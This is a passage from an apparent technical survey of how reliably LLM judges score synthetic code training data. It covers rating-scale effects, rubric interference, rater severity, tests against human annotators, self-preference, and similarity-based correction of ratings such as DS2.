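| Qwen2.5 70B | 1–5 | 35.7 | 51.8 | 12.5 |
| Qwen2.5 70B | 1–10 | 38.9 | 44.2 | 16.9 |
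| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–5 | 16.9 | 69.0 | 14.1 |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–10 | 34.3 | 33.8 | 31.9 |

The longer scale reduced ties for all twelve judges, but for five of them wrong answers increased more than right ones. InternLM's ties fell by 35 percentage points, of which 17.4 became right answers and 17.8 became wrong ones, about what random guessing would give. Llama 70B's right answers rose by 11.1 points and its wrong answers by 4.3. Adding steps to a scale therefore helps only if the judge can already tell the responses apart.

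The proposed remedy is the expected rating, which is the average of the possible ratings weighted by their probabilities. It needs no sampling, so the same prompt gives the same result each time. On ten collections of paired responses, it raised average accuracy from 0.76 to 0.80 for Llama 3.3 70B, from 0.78 to 0.82 for Selene 70B and from 0.74 to 0.80 for Phi-4, but lowered it from 0.74 to 0.64 for Qwen3 14B. Prometheus gave no usable result because it did not follow the instruction to reply with only a number.

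Another test by Girrbach and colleagues is closer to SCoder's choice among fifteen candidates. They collected responses from 22 models to each of 1,000 prompts and compared each judge's ranking of the responses with GPT-5 Mini's. Replacing ordinary ratings from 1 to 10 with expected ratings raised the rank correlation from 0.30 to 0.45 for Llama 3.3 70B and from 0.40 to 0.48 for Selene. For Qwen3 14B, it fell from 0.40 to −0.15, slightly worse than a random order. A small linear classifier trained on Qwen3's internal activations reached 0.46, so the useful information was still present in the model. Developers should test expected ratings on their chosen judge before using them, because they couldn't detect a failure like Qwen3's from the ratings alone.

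### Stable scores that people disagree with

In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) used the same responses to measure how stable judges' scores were and how well they agreed with people's scores. GPT-2, a very weak model by current standards, wrote three answers to each of 100 questions. Two small judges scored every answer three times from 0 to 100, and nine people also scored every answer.

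| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Identical score in all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with people's average score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average excess over people's score | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

Llama was the more stable judge but agreed less with people. The people's own scores correlated at 0.967 on average, so disagreement among them doesn't explain the judges' low correlations with them. Llama's correlation with people was 0.59 on factual questions but only 0.03 on mathematics, where Qwen reached 0.51. These figures are based on 60 answers per subject, but such a wide gap suggests that a judge can be stable on every subject and still be uninformative on one.

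The stability figures also depend on the settings. Tiwari does not report the temperature, and a low one would make almost any judge look consistent. In the experiment by Girrbach and colleagues, a Llama judge of the same size often gave ratings that differed from its most common one, even on a much shorter scale.

### The range of the scale

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* whether the numbers at the ends of the scale affect a judge's ratings. Six judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored items from six benchmarks on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Twelve graduate students scored 150 of the items on all three scales.

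They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC. In the version they use, it estimates

σ²_item / (σ²_item + σ²_rater + σ²_error),

the share of the variance that comes from real differences between items, where σ²_rater is the variance between lenient and harsh raters and σ²_error is everything left over. An ordinary correlation ignores leniency. If people rate three items 2, 3 and 4 and a judge rates them 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is a perfect 1 but the ICC is only 0.67.

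Averaging over the judges and over the people gave these results:

| Scale | ICC between judges and people | Average difference, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

The 0–5 scale did best, and it also beat 0–10 at all four temperatures that Li, Zhao and colleagues tried with Llama and Gemini. Its advantage is small, though, and on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chatbot questions, the 0–10 scale had the highest agreement (0.570, against 0.517 for 0–5). The comparison used only 25 items from each benchmark, so a gap of that size could easily be chance. The students used the same scales as the judges and agreed slightly less with one another on 0–10, so part of that scale's poor result may come from the students.

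This experiment is less useful for choosing between integer scales than the paper's title suggests. Judges and people could give fractions on all three scales, so the experiment varied the range of the numbers without limiting the number of steps. With whole numbers, a 0–5 scale has six steps and SCoder's has ten. Switching from SCoder's scale to 0–5 would create more ties among fifteen candidates, an effect the results don't show.

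Comparing each judge with itself is more informative. Li, Zhao and colleagues converted each judge's scores on the three scales to a common range and computed the ICC between them. The ICC averaged 0.949 for judging toxicity but only 0.740 on MT-Bench, where Mistral 7B's was 0.479. The judges ran at temperature 1, so ordinary noise must account for some of the disagreement. Even so, a developer who scores half a pool from 0 to 5 and the other half from 0 to 10 should not expect to merge the results by doubling the first set.

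Judges can also agree well across a mixed pool but poorly within its parts. The average of the six judges had an estimated reliability of 0.944 across all the benchmarks together, but only 0.632 on MT-Bench and 0.573 on a benchmark of summaries. The pooled figure mostly reflects large, obvious differences between items. A developer who tests a judge on a pool full of broken examples may get a similarly high figure, and then use the judge to choose among examples that are all fairly good, where it may be less reliable.

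### Wording, labels and reference answers

Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, kept a five-step scale but changed how the prompt presented it. They set the temperature to 0 to suppress sampling noise. In some prompts they described the ratings from 5 down to 1, or in random order, instead of from 1 up to 5. In others they replaced the digits with letters or Roman numerals. They had five judges score four collections and checked how well the scores still correlated with GPT-4.1's scores and, for two collections, with human scores.

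For GPT-4o, the rank correlations mostly changed by no more than about 0.03. Qwen3 8B was much more sensitive. On Vicuna Bench, which has 320 responses, its correlation with GPT-4.1 fell from 0.66 to 0.55 when the rubric listed the scores from 5 to 1, and to 0.51 when it listed them in random order. On the much larger BiGGen Bench, the correlation stayed at 0.65 with the reversed order and fell to 0.61 with the random order, so the small sample may partly explain the size of the drop on Vicuna Bench.

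Listing the ratings from 5 down to 1 raised GPT-4o's correlation with human scores on BiGGen Bench from 0.569 to 0.585. Li, Dou and colleagues recommend trying unconventional prompts like this one but advise against a random order, even though a random order raised the correlation more, to 0.596. These differences are so small that a developer has little reason to prefer any of the three orders, but it makes sense to use the same one for the whole pool.

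Reference answers had a larger effect. Prompts sometimes include a sample answer with its score to show the judge what that score means. When the sample had a score from 1 to 4, DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen3 judges tended to give the new response a similar score. A sample with a 5 did not have this effect and usually gave the best agreement with people. It also stopped DeepSeek-V3 from giving more than half the responses a 5. It is therefore better to include a reference answer that merits a 5, or none at all. Synthetic problems like SCoder's are new, so they usually have no reference answer.

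A developer who ranks the pool instead of using a threshold can ignore a new prompt that shifts every score equally, but not one that changes the order. Son, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, provide evidence that the order can be fairly stable. They gave judges research-level mathematics problems, each with ten proposed solutions, of which five were correct. The judges rated each solution 64 times from 1 to 10, and Son, Yang and colleagues averaged the ratings. They then repeated the scoring with a 0–7 prompt for grading proofs and with a prompt that asked only whether the solution was correct. The rank correlations between the resulting scores were:

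| Prompts compared | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 and 0–7 | 0.961 | 0.954 |
| 1–10 and correct or not | 0.938 | 0.950 |
| 0–7 and correct or not | 0.912 | 0.915 |

The ranking thus stayed much the same despite large changes in the scale, but two features of the experiment made that result more likely. First, the comparison of prompts left out the Qwen3 judges, whose scores clustered near 10, especially those of the largest, while GPT-OSS judges used much of the 1–10 range. Second, averaging 64 calls removes most of the noise. It also allows finer rankings, since one call with a yes-or-no prompt can give only two distinct scores, but an average of 64 calls can give as many as 65. In a separate analysis, averages of eight calls differed from averages of 64 by less than half a point on the ten-point scale. A single call, which is all most developers can run per example on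 a large pool, would give a less stable ranking.

Even two sets of scores with a correlation of 0.95 can select different examples. If the scores follow a joint normal distribution, the top tenth under one set shares only about 78% of its examples with the top tenth under the other. The rest are mostly borderline cases, so the loss may be small, but two developers with the same pool and the same judge would still train on noticeably different data.

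A ranking can be stable but only moderately accurate. In the main experiment by Son and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B ranked a correct solution above a wrong one about 71% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Qwen3-235B reached 69% even though its scores were near 10, perhaps because averaging turns an occasional 8 or 9 into a usable difference. The same model scores each solution under all three prompts, so if it misses a flaw in the mathematics, the three scores can all be high and close together.

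### All aspects in one call, or one call for each

SCoder's prompt asks for ten ratings in one reply. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) tests whether the other criteria in a prompt affect the rating on each one. Four open judges rated responses in two ways: with a separate call for every criterion, and with all the criteria in a single call. The largest judge, Qwen3-32B, gave these results:

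| Collection | Criteria per response | Individual ratings that stayed the same | Responses on which every rating stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical, yes or no) | Up to 10 | 88.7% | 36% |
| ResearchQA (scientific, 0–4) | About 7.5 | 72.0% | 25% |
| FLASK (general, 1–5) | 3 | 70.1% | 41% |

Llama 3.1 8B did worse, with every rating unchanged for only 8%, 12% and 24% of responses. Noise explains little of this, because each judge gave the same rating at least 98% of the time when the same prompt was repeated. The prompt's other criteria changed the ratings, an effect the paper calls rubric interference.

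Interference grew with the number of criteria. On ResearchQA, the average difference between Qwen3-32B's joint and separate ratings rose from 0.20 points with two criteria to 0.36 with eight. Reordering the criteria left every rating unchanged for only 22% of responses. When the prompt also contained criteria from unrelated conversations, which the judge should have ignored, the figure was 20%.

These changes can cancel out in a total, as in one FLASK example where a response filled in a blank with "business ethics management" and gave no source. In separate calls, Qwen3-14B rated it 3 for comprehension, 3 for factuality and 4 for readability. In a single call, it gave 4, 2 and 4. The plain sum is 10 both times, but the score drops from 13 to 12 if factuality counts double and rises from 13 to 14 if comprehension does. If a developer uses unequal weights, interference can therefore change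 the score even when it wouldn't change a plain sum.

Across many responses, the totals from the two procedures correlated at 0.90–0.94 on ResearchQA and 0.77–0.85 on FLASK. The ResearchQA correlations are probably inflated, because its responses have between one and eight criteria and those with more criteria tend to have higher totals under both procedures. FLASK always uses three criteria, so it is the better guide to a fixed rubric, although errors have more chance to cancel out across ten aspects than across three. Qwen3-32B's correlation on FLASK was 0.79. At that level, again assuming a normal distribution, about 55% of the examples in the top tenth under one procedure would also be in the top tenth under the other.

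#### Halo and its measurement

Halo, the influence of a general impression, pulls ratings together, whereas interference pushed two ratings apart in the FLASK example. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) measured halo in an audit whose hypotheses and tests he fixed before collecting the data. Twelve judges from four providers scored 2,377 student essays, 1,400 in English and 977 in Portuguese. The Portuguese essays were practice for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, whose rubric has five aspects, each worth up to 200 points. Each judge scored every essay in its sample at least three times.

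Sunkavalli fitted a statistical model that predicts each rating from the essay's quality, the judge's severity and the aspect's difficulty. Halo should show up in the prediction errors. If a judge often rates both an essay's grammar and its argument higher than predicted, the errors for the two aspects will correlate.

When Sunkavalli compared judges and people on the same essays and rubric, no judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two human raters. The planned comparison had suggested that the judges had at least as much halo as trained people, but the judges' figures came from the Brazilian rubric and the people's from two sets of English essays with different rubrics. The result depended on the measuring instrument, so comparing a halo figure for a ten-aspect code rubric with one for an essay rubric would tell us little. Scoring each aspect in a separate call halved the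 judges' halo, a finding that does not depend on any comparison with people.

#### What ten aspects in one call involve

These results give more reason to doubt that SCoder's ten ratings, which come from one reply, have independent errors. Interference also makes each rating depend on which other aspects are in the list. A developer might sensibly shorten the prompt by dropping relevance and the presence of code, which hardly vary among SCoder's candidates. But this could change the other eight ratings, and weights fitted to the old ratings might no longer suit the new ones. Reordering the aspects carries the same risk. A developer who edits the rubric should rescore a sample with both versions before reusing the weights.

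Separate calls avoid this dependence on the list, but they don't necessarily give better ratings. On HealthBench, Qwen3-32B agreed with GPT-4.1 on 83.0% of verdicts from separate calls and 81.5% from joint ones. Qwen3-8B agreed more often in joint calls (77.3%) than in separate ones (72.9%). Checking one criterion can give useful context for another, such as when a check of code's correctness finds a bug that also matters for consistency.

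*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges* proposes keeping the single call and retraining the judge to analyze each criterion much as it would if it saw that criterion alone. On ResearchQA, the share of responses on which Qwen3-8B gave the same ratings whether it saw the criteria together or separately rose from 22% to 59%. On HealthBench, however, its agreement with GPT-4.1 in joint calls fell from 77.3% to 73.1%. A judge trained to match its own separate verdicts also learns the mistakes in them.

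In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tried both joint and separate calls with much newer judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash). They used 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion, all with human judgments. They mainly asked whether cheaper models that return only probabilities can replace such judges, and they reached the same answer with joint and separate calls. This suggests that separate calls did not make the judges dramatically more accurate, but it leaves open how many individual ratings changed.

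#### The cost of separate calls

Scoring ten aspects in separate calls takes ten requests per example, but Rao and Callison-Burch found that the cost rises far less than the number of requests. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the example and general instructions take 1,800 tokens, each aspect's definition takes 50, the judge writes 50 tokens per aspect, and an output token costs five times as much as an input token.

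| Procedure | Input tokens | Output, in input-token equivalents | Total | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 2,300 | 2,500 | 4,800 | 1.0 |
| Ten calls | 18,500 | 2,500 | 21,000 | 4.4 |
| Ten calls, repeated text at a tenth of the price | 3,920 | 2,500 | 6,420 | 1.3 |

The last row assumes that the provider gives a discount when many requests begin with the same text. To get the discount, the developer has to put the example before the definition of the aspect. The calculation also assumes that ten short explanations contain no more words in total than one long reply. If the judge reasoned at length before each answer, separate calls would be much more expensive.

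For SCoder, collecting each of the ten ratings in a separate call would have taken 100,000 calls for the 10,000 examples GPT-4o rated, which many developers could afford. The scorer would have needed at least nine million calls for each synthesizer. A compromise is to collect the large judge's ratings in separate calls and train the scorer to return all ten at once. The scorer would then learn from cleaner ratings, but its own ratings could still interfere with one another.

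### Severity and changes of version

The largest effect in Sunkavalli's audit was severity, a judge's general tendency to score low or high. On the Brazilian exam's scale of 0 to 1,000, the average scores of the harshest and most lenient judges differed by 219 points for the same essays. But all the judges' correlations with human scores were between 0.47 and 0.56, so a developer who compared them by correlation alone would miss the difference in severity.

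Rewording the rubric changed the ranking of judges by harshness only a little in Portuguese, but considerably in English. Sunkavalli measured this with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of judges in the same order under both wordings minus the share in the opposite order. It was 0.89 in Portuguese and 0.56 in English, so the new wording reversed about 22% of the pairs in English.

Severity matters to a developer who uses a fixed threshold, because it can change when a provider updates a model. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, each pair from the same provider, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5. Severity shifted in all five pairs, by as much as 133 points, which is proportional to 1.2 points on a 0–9 scale. If quality scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and half the pool passes the threshold, a new version that is 1.2 points harsher would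 pass only about 12% of the pool.

Mixing versions also distorts a ranking. If the old version scores one half of that pool and the harsher version scores the other, about 91% of the top tenth will come from the first half, even if both halves are equally good. A developer may not be able to keep using the old version, because a provider can withdraw it. Sunkavalli lost access to Sonnet 4 after it had scored the Portuguese essays but before it could score the English ones.

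Adding a constant to the new version's scores corrects only part of the change. In four of the five comparisons, the judge's agreement with people changed along with its severity, so the scores must not all have shifted by the same amount. Rescoring the entire pool with one version is safest. If that costs too much, the developer can score a sample with both versions and use the results to put their scores on the same scale.

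Sunkavalli also found that rescoring the same 20 essays at intervals was enough to detect four of the five shifts. Detecting the smallest shift took about 100 essays. A developer scoring training data could set aside a similar sample and rescore it before each new batch.

More calls to the same judge do not solve these problems. Two calls per essay were enough to give every judge's scores a dependability (how well they would reproduce in further calls) of at least 0.80. But on three of the four English essay sets, averaging three calls still left the judges less accurate than a second trained person. Correcting a judge's severity by comparing it with 30 to 100 essays that people had scored removed most of the correctable error. At a pass mark, this reduced the worst-case share of essays that a judge wrongly failed from 56% to 10%. Disagreements about particular essays remained, because the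 correction moves all of a judge's scores together.

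## Checks against people, program tests and similar examples

Scoring an example twice shows whether the two ratings agree, but not whether either is right. To check that, developers usually compare the judge's ratings with people's, and for code they can also run the program. If both are too expensive for a whole pool, they can compare each rating with the judge's ratings of similar examples, which is a weaker check.

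### Deciding whether a judge can replace a person

People disagree with one another, so there is no obvious pass mark for a judge's agreement with people. A correlation of 0.5 with human ratings is poor if two people's ratings correlate at 0.9, but good if they correlate at 0.4. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, therefore ask whether the judge is closer to a group of annotators than one of the group's own members is. Their test needs at least three annotators and typically 50 to 100 examples:

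1. Leave out one annotator.
2. For each example, measure how far the judge's rating lies from the remaining annotators' ratings, and do the same for the annotator left out. For numerical ratings, the distance is the square root of the average squared difference.
3. Compute ρ_J, the share of examples on which the judge is at least as close as the annotator, and ρ_A, the share on which the annotator is at least as close as the judge. Ties count towards both.
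4. Test whether ρ_J is significantly larger than ρ_A − ε, where ε is an allowance for the judge's lower cost.
5. Repeat this for every annotator, correct for running several tests, and accept the judge if it wins against at least half of them.

Say three programmers rate the correctness of the faulty second-largest function at 3, 4 and 6, and the judge gives it a 4.

| Annotator left out | Remaining ratings | Judge's distance | Annotator's distance | Closer |
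|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, who gave a 3 | 4 and 6 | 1.41 | 2.24 | Judge |
| B, who gave a 4 | 3 and 6 | 1.58 | 1.58 | Tie |
| C, who gave a 6 | 3 and 4 | 0.71 | 2.55 | Judge |

Calderon and colleagues set ε, the allowance that lets a slightly worse judge pass, at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. Suppose a skilled annotator is closer on 35 of 100 examples, the judge is closer on 30, and they tie on 35. Counting ties for both, ρ_A is 0.70 and ρ_J is 0.65, and the per-example difference has a standard deviation of 0.81. The test statistic is (0.05 − 0.15)/(0.81/√100) = −1.24, which is not significant. With the same proportions on 400 examples it is −2.47, which is significant, so the judge wins even though the annotator is still closer more often.

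Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. In the dataset closest to scoring training data, thirteen people rated prompts for quality from 1 to 5. GPT-4o-mini won against 92% of these people, GPT-4o against 69% and Gemini 1.5 Flash against 31%, yet the three models' correlations with people were almost equal (0.46, 0.47 and 0.44). A likely reason is that a judge's leniency affects the distance in step 2 but not the correlation. A judge that fails this test may therefore still rank examples well.

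The results also varied by aspect. When rating summaries, most of the models passed on coherence and relevance but failed on consistency and fluency. A model's pass on one aspect therefore doesn't show that it will pass on another, so a developer using SCoder's rubric would need ten separate tests.

The original test requires the same annotators to rate every example, which is impractical in large projects. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It draws three human ratings of each example, replaces one with the judge's, and compares the agreement within the two sets of three. The judge passes if we can be confident that the replacement increases disagreement by less than 10%. For example, if human agreement is 0.60 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, disagreement is 0.40, so any fall in agreement must be less than 0.04.

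Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. The models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations with default prompts, and in 95 with the best prompt for each combination. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets but GPT-5.6 Terra on only 8 of 17, so even a recent judge needs checking on the task it will be used for. On a collection of 10,000 prompts, replacing one person with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite raised agreement from 0.37 to 0.43, while replacing one with Qwen3 14B lowered it to 0.15.

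One of the datasets is a collection of small images with known correct answers. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate on it as the average person, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. But people were right about 94% of these images. If people share a mistake, a judge does better on the test by making it too. For example, three programmers who all overlook repeated values would give the second-largest function high marks, and a judge that also overlooked them would seem an excellent replacement for the programmers.

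The test also means little if people hardly agree with each other. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a judge that answered at random began to pass when human agreement fell below 0.1, so they recommend using the test only where agreement is at least 0.2.

### Judges that rate their relatives

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to overrate text written by itself or a related model. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (Fetanat, 2026) cites a 2024 paper on this effect, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, as evidence that judges can favour familiar-looking answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that judges also tend to accept wrong answers from their own provider's models. SCoder is exposed to both problems because GPT-4o wrote the synthesizers' first training examples and supplied the ratings for the scorer.

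A higher average for related models doesn't prove self-preference, because their text may really be better. People's ratings can separate the two explanations. If J is the judge's average rating and H is people's average, the excess is

(J_own − H_own) − (J_other − H_other).

For example, a judge might give examples from its own model family an average of 7.8 and other examples 7.1, while people give them 7.0 and 6.8. The judge's gap is 0.7 and people's is 0.2, so the judge favors its own family by 0.5 points more than people do. In a pool with several authors, a bonus of that size moves many borderline examples from the judge's family above the cut-off.

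If one model wrote the whole pool, the bonus affects the ranking only if it varies between examples. That could happen among SCoder's fifteen candidates for a snippet, since some may resemble GPT-4o's own style more than others and win for that reason. Comparing averages for whole families would miss this, so a developer would have to check whether people also prefer the winners.

### Correctness ratings against program tests

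Running a program gives a standard that doesn't depend on taste. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Code LLM-as-a-Judge via Constrained Perturbation and Calibration*, built a collection of 1,962 programs scored from 0 to 5, where a higher score means the program needs less repair. They started from working solutions to difficult problems and had models damage them by set rules, such as introducing an off-by-one error or giving every variable a one-letter name. Programs that score 3 to 5 pass all their tests and differ only in how well written they are. Those that score 1 or 2 fail at least one test, and those that score 0 are answers to a different problem.

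Wang and colleagues tested judges built on DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, two models from 2025. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect classification:

| What the judge had to recognise | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| An answer to a different problem | Above 0.75 in most cases |
| A program that works (judge with a single prompt) | 0.35–0.40 |
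| Well-written code among working programs | 0.05–0.15 |
| A need for large rather than small repairs | Below 0.10 |

If half the programs work and the judge errs equally often in both directions, the coefficient is twice the accuracy minus 1. A value of 0.35–0.40 then means the judge is right about 68–70% of the time. A more elaborate judge that could run the code raised the coefficient by about a fifth. Stronger models may do better, but the pattern is a reason for caution about rubrics like SCoder's, where several aspects concern how well the code is written.

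The judges were also too harsh. With answers to different problems excluded, the programs' true scores averaged 2.94, while even the most generous judge averaged 2.36. In Tiwari's experiment, by contrast, judges gave weak answers higher scores than people did. The direction of the error can change with the material, so a developer who uses a fixed threshold should check it on examples from the pool.

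#### Approval of code that cannot run

Fetanat found a much cruder failure. He generated new answers to 421 Python problems with Qwen2.5 7B and two further-trained versions of it. For reasons he could not determine, 63% and 67% of the two trained versions' answers were not valid Python, mostly because of a superfluous closing bracket. A judge from the same family, Qwen2.5 72B, read each answer alongside a reference solution. For the version with the most invalid answers:

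| | Share of answers | Approved by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Valid Python | 33.1% | 83.4% |
| Invalid Python | 66.9% | 60.6% |

Approved invalid answers therefore make up 0.669 × 0.606 = 40.5% of all answers, and approved valid ones make up 27.6%, so about 59% of the approved programs could not run. None of the invalid answers passed the tests. Fetanat did not compare judges from other families, so this isn't evidence of self-preference.

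Generating more answers hid the damage to the model. With 128 attempts per problem, the judge approved at least one answer on 96.4% of problems, but at least one answer passed the tests on only 28.3%. The judge's approval rate for the damaged version was 16 points below the original model's with one attempt, but the gap was only 0.7 points with 128. Taking the best of several candidates carries the same risk. If a judge approves each faulty program with probability 0.6 and its errors are independent, it will almost certainly approve at least one of fifteen faulty programs.

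A syntax check takes almost no compute and would have removed every invalid answer, but the remaining approvals would still have been unreliable. After the check, the judge still approved at least one of the damaged version's answers on 66.5% of the problems, more than twice the share of problems with an answer that passed the tests.

#### Tests written by a model

Synthetic problems usually come without tests, but a model can write them. In *Scoring Verifiers*, Ficek, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) compared such tests with reward models, which score a program without running it. For each problem, they took five solutions of different quality and ranked them by how many of a large set of trusted tests each one passed. Then they checked how often each method identified the best solution and the worst. Guessing would be right 20% of the time in each case.

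| Method | HumanEval+, best | HumanEval+, worst | MBPP+, best | MBPP+, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten tests by Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 79.1% | 80.7% | 68.5% | 73.9% |
| Ten tests by o3-mini | 88.2% | 84.0% | 79.9% | 80.1% |
| Reward model, AceCodeRM 32B | 77.4% | 53.5% | 74.9% | 39.2% |

The reward model was about as good as Qwen's tests at finding the best solution but much worse at finding the worst. The tests therefore seem better for a developer who mainly wants to keep faulty programs out of the training set. Ficek and colleagues suggest that the reward models may give a program a higher score for its good qualities even when it doesn't work.

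#### What tests miss

A faulty program can pass every test if nobody wrote one that exposes the fault. The faulty second-largest function, for example, passes any set of tests without repeated values. A short list of tests can leave out many cases. The original HumanEval has about ten tests per problem, while the extended version has 764.

Tests can also fail a correct program when the problem is vague. MBPP's problems do not state the function name that its tests call, so a correct solution with another name fails. When Fetanat supplied the names in a separate run, the original model solved 79.4% of MBPP problems at least once in 128 attempts, up from 12.5%. A judge that reads the problem can detect such an omission.

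The judge can also detect when an explanation contradicts the code or a problem is too trivial to be worth learning from, which tests cannot. But the low coefficients for well-written code show that a judge can have all the relevant text and still do a poor job of rating it. It is sensible to use tests to determine whether the code works, and to use the judge's other ratings only after checking them against people's.

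### Correcting ratings with similar examples

Most instruction examples have no tests, and people can rate only a small sample. In *Improving Data Efficiency via Curating LLM-Driven Rating Systems*, Pang, Wei and colleagues (2024) instead check a judge's scores against the rest of the pool. Their method, DS2, estimates how often the judge gives the wrong score without knowing any correct scores, then corrects the most suspicious ones.

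They collected 300,000 examples from five public datasets. GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B each rated every example from 1 to 10 for rarity, complexity, informativeness and overall quality. Pang and colleagues merged the ratings from 1 to 4 and those of 9 and 10, which gave a scale from 0 to 5. They describe a judge's errors with a transition matrix T, whose entry

T_ij = P(rated j | true score i)

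is the probability that an example with true score i receives a rating of j. A perfect judge has ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else.

To estimate T, they turn every example into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and find each example's two nearest neighbours. They assume that all three examples have the same true score, so any disagreement between the three ratings must come from the judge. They also assume that the judge's errors on the three examples are independent and that T is the same throughout the pool.

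#### An example with two scores

Take a judge that rates examples only as high or low. Let p be the share of examples that are truly good, u the probability that a good example gets a high rating, and v the probability that a bad one does. Under the assumptions, the chances that one, two or all three examples in a group of neighbours get high ratings are

m₁ = pu + (1 − p)v,
m₂ = pu² + (1 − p)v²,
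m₃ = pu³ + (1 − p)v³,

where m₂ refers to two particular members of the group. The developer can count all three frequencies in the pool. Suppose they are 0.52, 0.388 and 0.3076. The solution has four steps:

1. The sum of the unknown rates is u + v = (m₃ − m₁m₂)/(m₂ − m₁²) = 0.10584/0.1176 = 0.9.
2. Their product is uv = 0.9m₁ − m₂ = 0.468 − 0.388 = 0.08.
3. The two numbers with a sum of 0.9 and a product of 0.08 are 0.8 and 0.1. If good examples are more likely than bad ones to get high ratings, u is 0.8 and v is 0.1.
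4. The share of good examples is p = (0.52 − 0.1)/(0.8 − 0.1) = 0.6.

The judge therefore underrates 20% of the good examples and overrates 10% of the bad ones. Pairs of neighbours alone could not have shown this, because a judge that never overrates a bad example could produce the same m₁ and m₂ in a pool where about 70% are good. Its m₃, however, would be 0.290 instead of 0.308. The principle is the same with six scores, but there are 35 unknowns, 30 in the matrix and five for the shares of the true scores.

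The matrix gives the number of wrong ratings but doesn't identify them. In a pool of 1,000 such examples, 10% of the 400 that deserve a low rating get a high one, and 20% of the 600 that deserve a high rating get a low one. So 40 of the 520 high ratings and 120 of the 480 low ratings are wrong. To find them, DS2 ranks the examples with each rating by how well they agree with their neighbours. It treats the 40 high ratings and 120 low ratings that agree least as errors, and replaces them with scores based on their neighbours. DS2 also limits the number of changes, because otherwise it would lower the scores of many good examples towards 3, the most common rating. It then selects the examples with the highest corrected scores and breaks ties by diversity.

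#### Errors of the three raters

According to the estimated matrices, GPT-4o-mini mostly confused neighbouring scores, such as 3 and 4. Llama and Mistral gave a large share of the pool a 3 and made more errors, including larger ones, with Llama the worst of the three. The table shows how many examples had a rating that differed from their neighbours' by at most one point on average:

| Rater | Before correction | After correction |
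|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 81.0% | 82.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 70.2% | 80.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.3% | 78.8% |

Pang and colleagues cite the increase as support for the assumption that neighbours share a true score. The support is weak because the correction replaces ratings with ones closer to the neighbours' and would raise these figures even if the assumption were false.

#### Training on the corrected scores

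To see whether the correction helped, Pang and colleagues selected 10,000 examples with and without it and fine-tuned three models on them. The figures are averages over five benchmarks, which cover knowledge, truthfulness, mathematics, reasoning and questions in several languages:

| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 random examples | 57.4 | 49.3 | 35.8 |
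| All 300,000 examples | 57.7 | 50.6 | 38.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini's ratings, before and after | 60.2, 61.4 | 51.5, 52.0 | 36.1, 36.6 |
| Llama's ratings, before and after | 59.2, 60.2 | 50.0, 51.1 | 35.5, 37.4 |
| Mistral's ratings, before and after | 60.7, 61.1 | 51.4, 51.4 | 37.7, 38.0 |

The correction improved eight of the nine results and left one unchanged, with an average gain of about 0.8 points. For Llama 3.1, most of the advantage over random selection was there before any correction. For Llama 2, no selection beat training on the whole pool.

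The gain in the average from 60.2 to 61.4 comes mostly from one benchmark. Accuracy on the mathematics test rose from 62.0% to 67.5%, which adds 1.1 points to the average. Pang and colleagues used only 200 questions from that test, so the rise is eleven questions. The other four results rose by 0.15 points on average. The consistent direction across raters and models is better evidence for the correction than this one comparison.

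#### When neighbours have different true scores

Replacing `sorted(nums)` with `sorted(set(nums))` in the second-largest function fixes the error with repeated values. The embeddings of the faulty and repaired versions would be almost identical, but their true correctness scores are far apart. If a judge rightly gives the faulty version a 1 and two repaired versions a 5, DS2 may treat the 1 as an error and raise it.

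In the two-score example, suppose the judge never makes a mistake and 60% of the examples in the pool are good. In 80% of groups the neighbours share a true score, and in the rest their scores are unrelated. The frequencies are then 0.6, 0.552 and 0.5232, and the equations give u = 0.95 and v = 0.05. Before any limit on the number of changes is applied, DS2 would change about 51 of every 1,000 ratings, all of which were already right.

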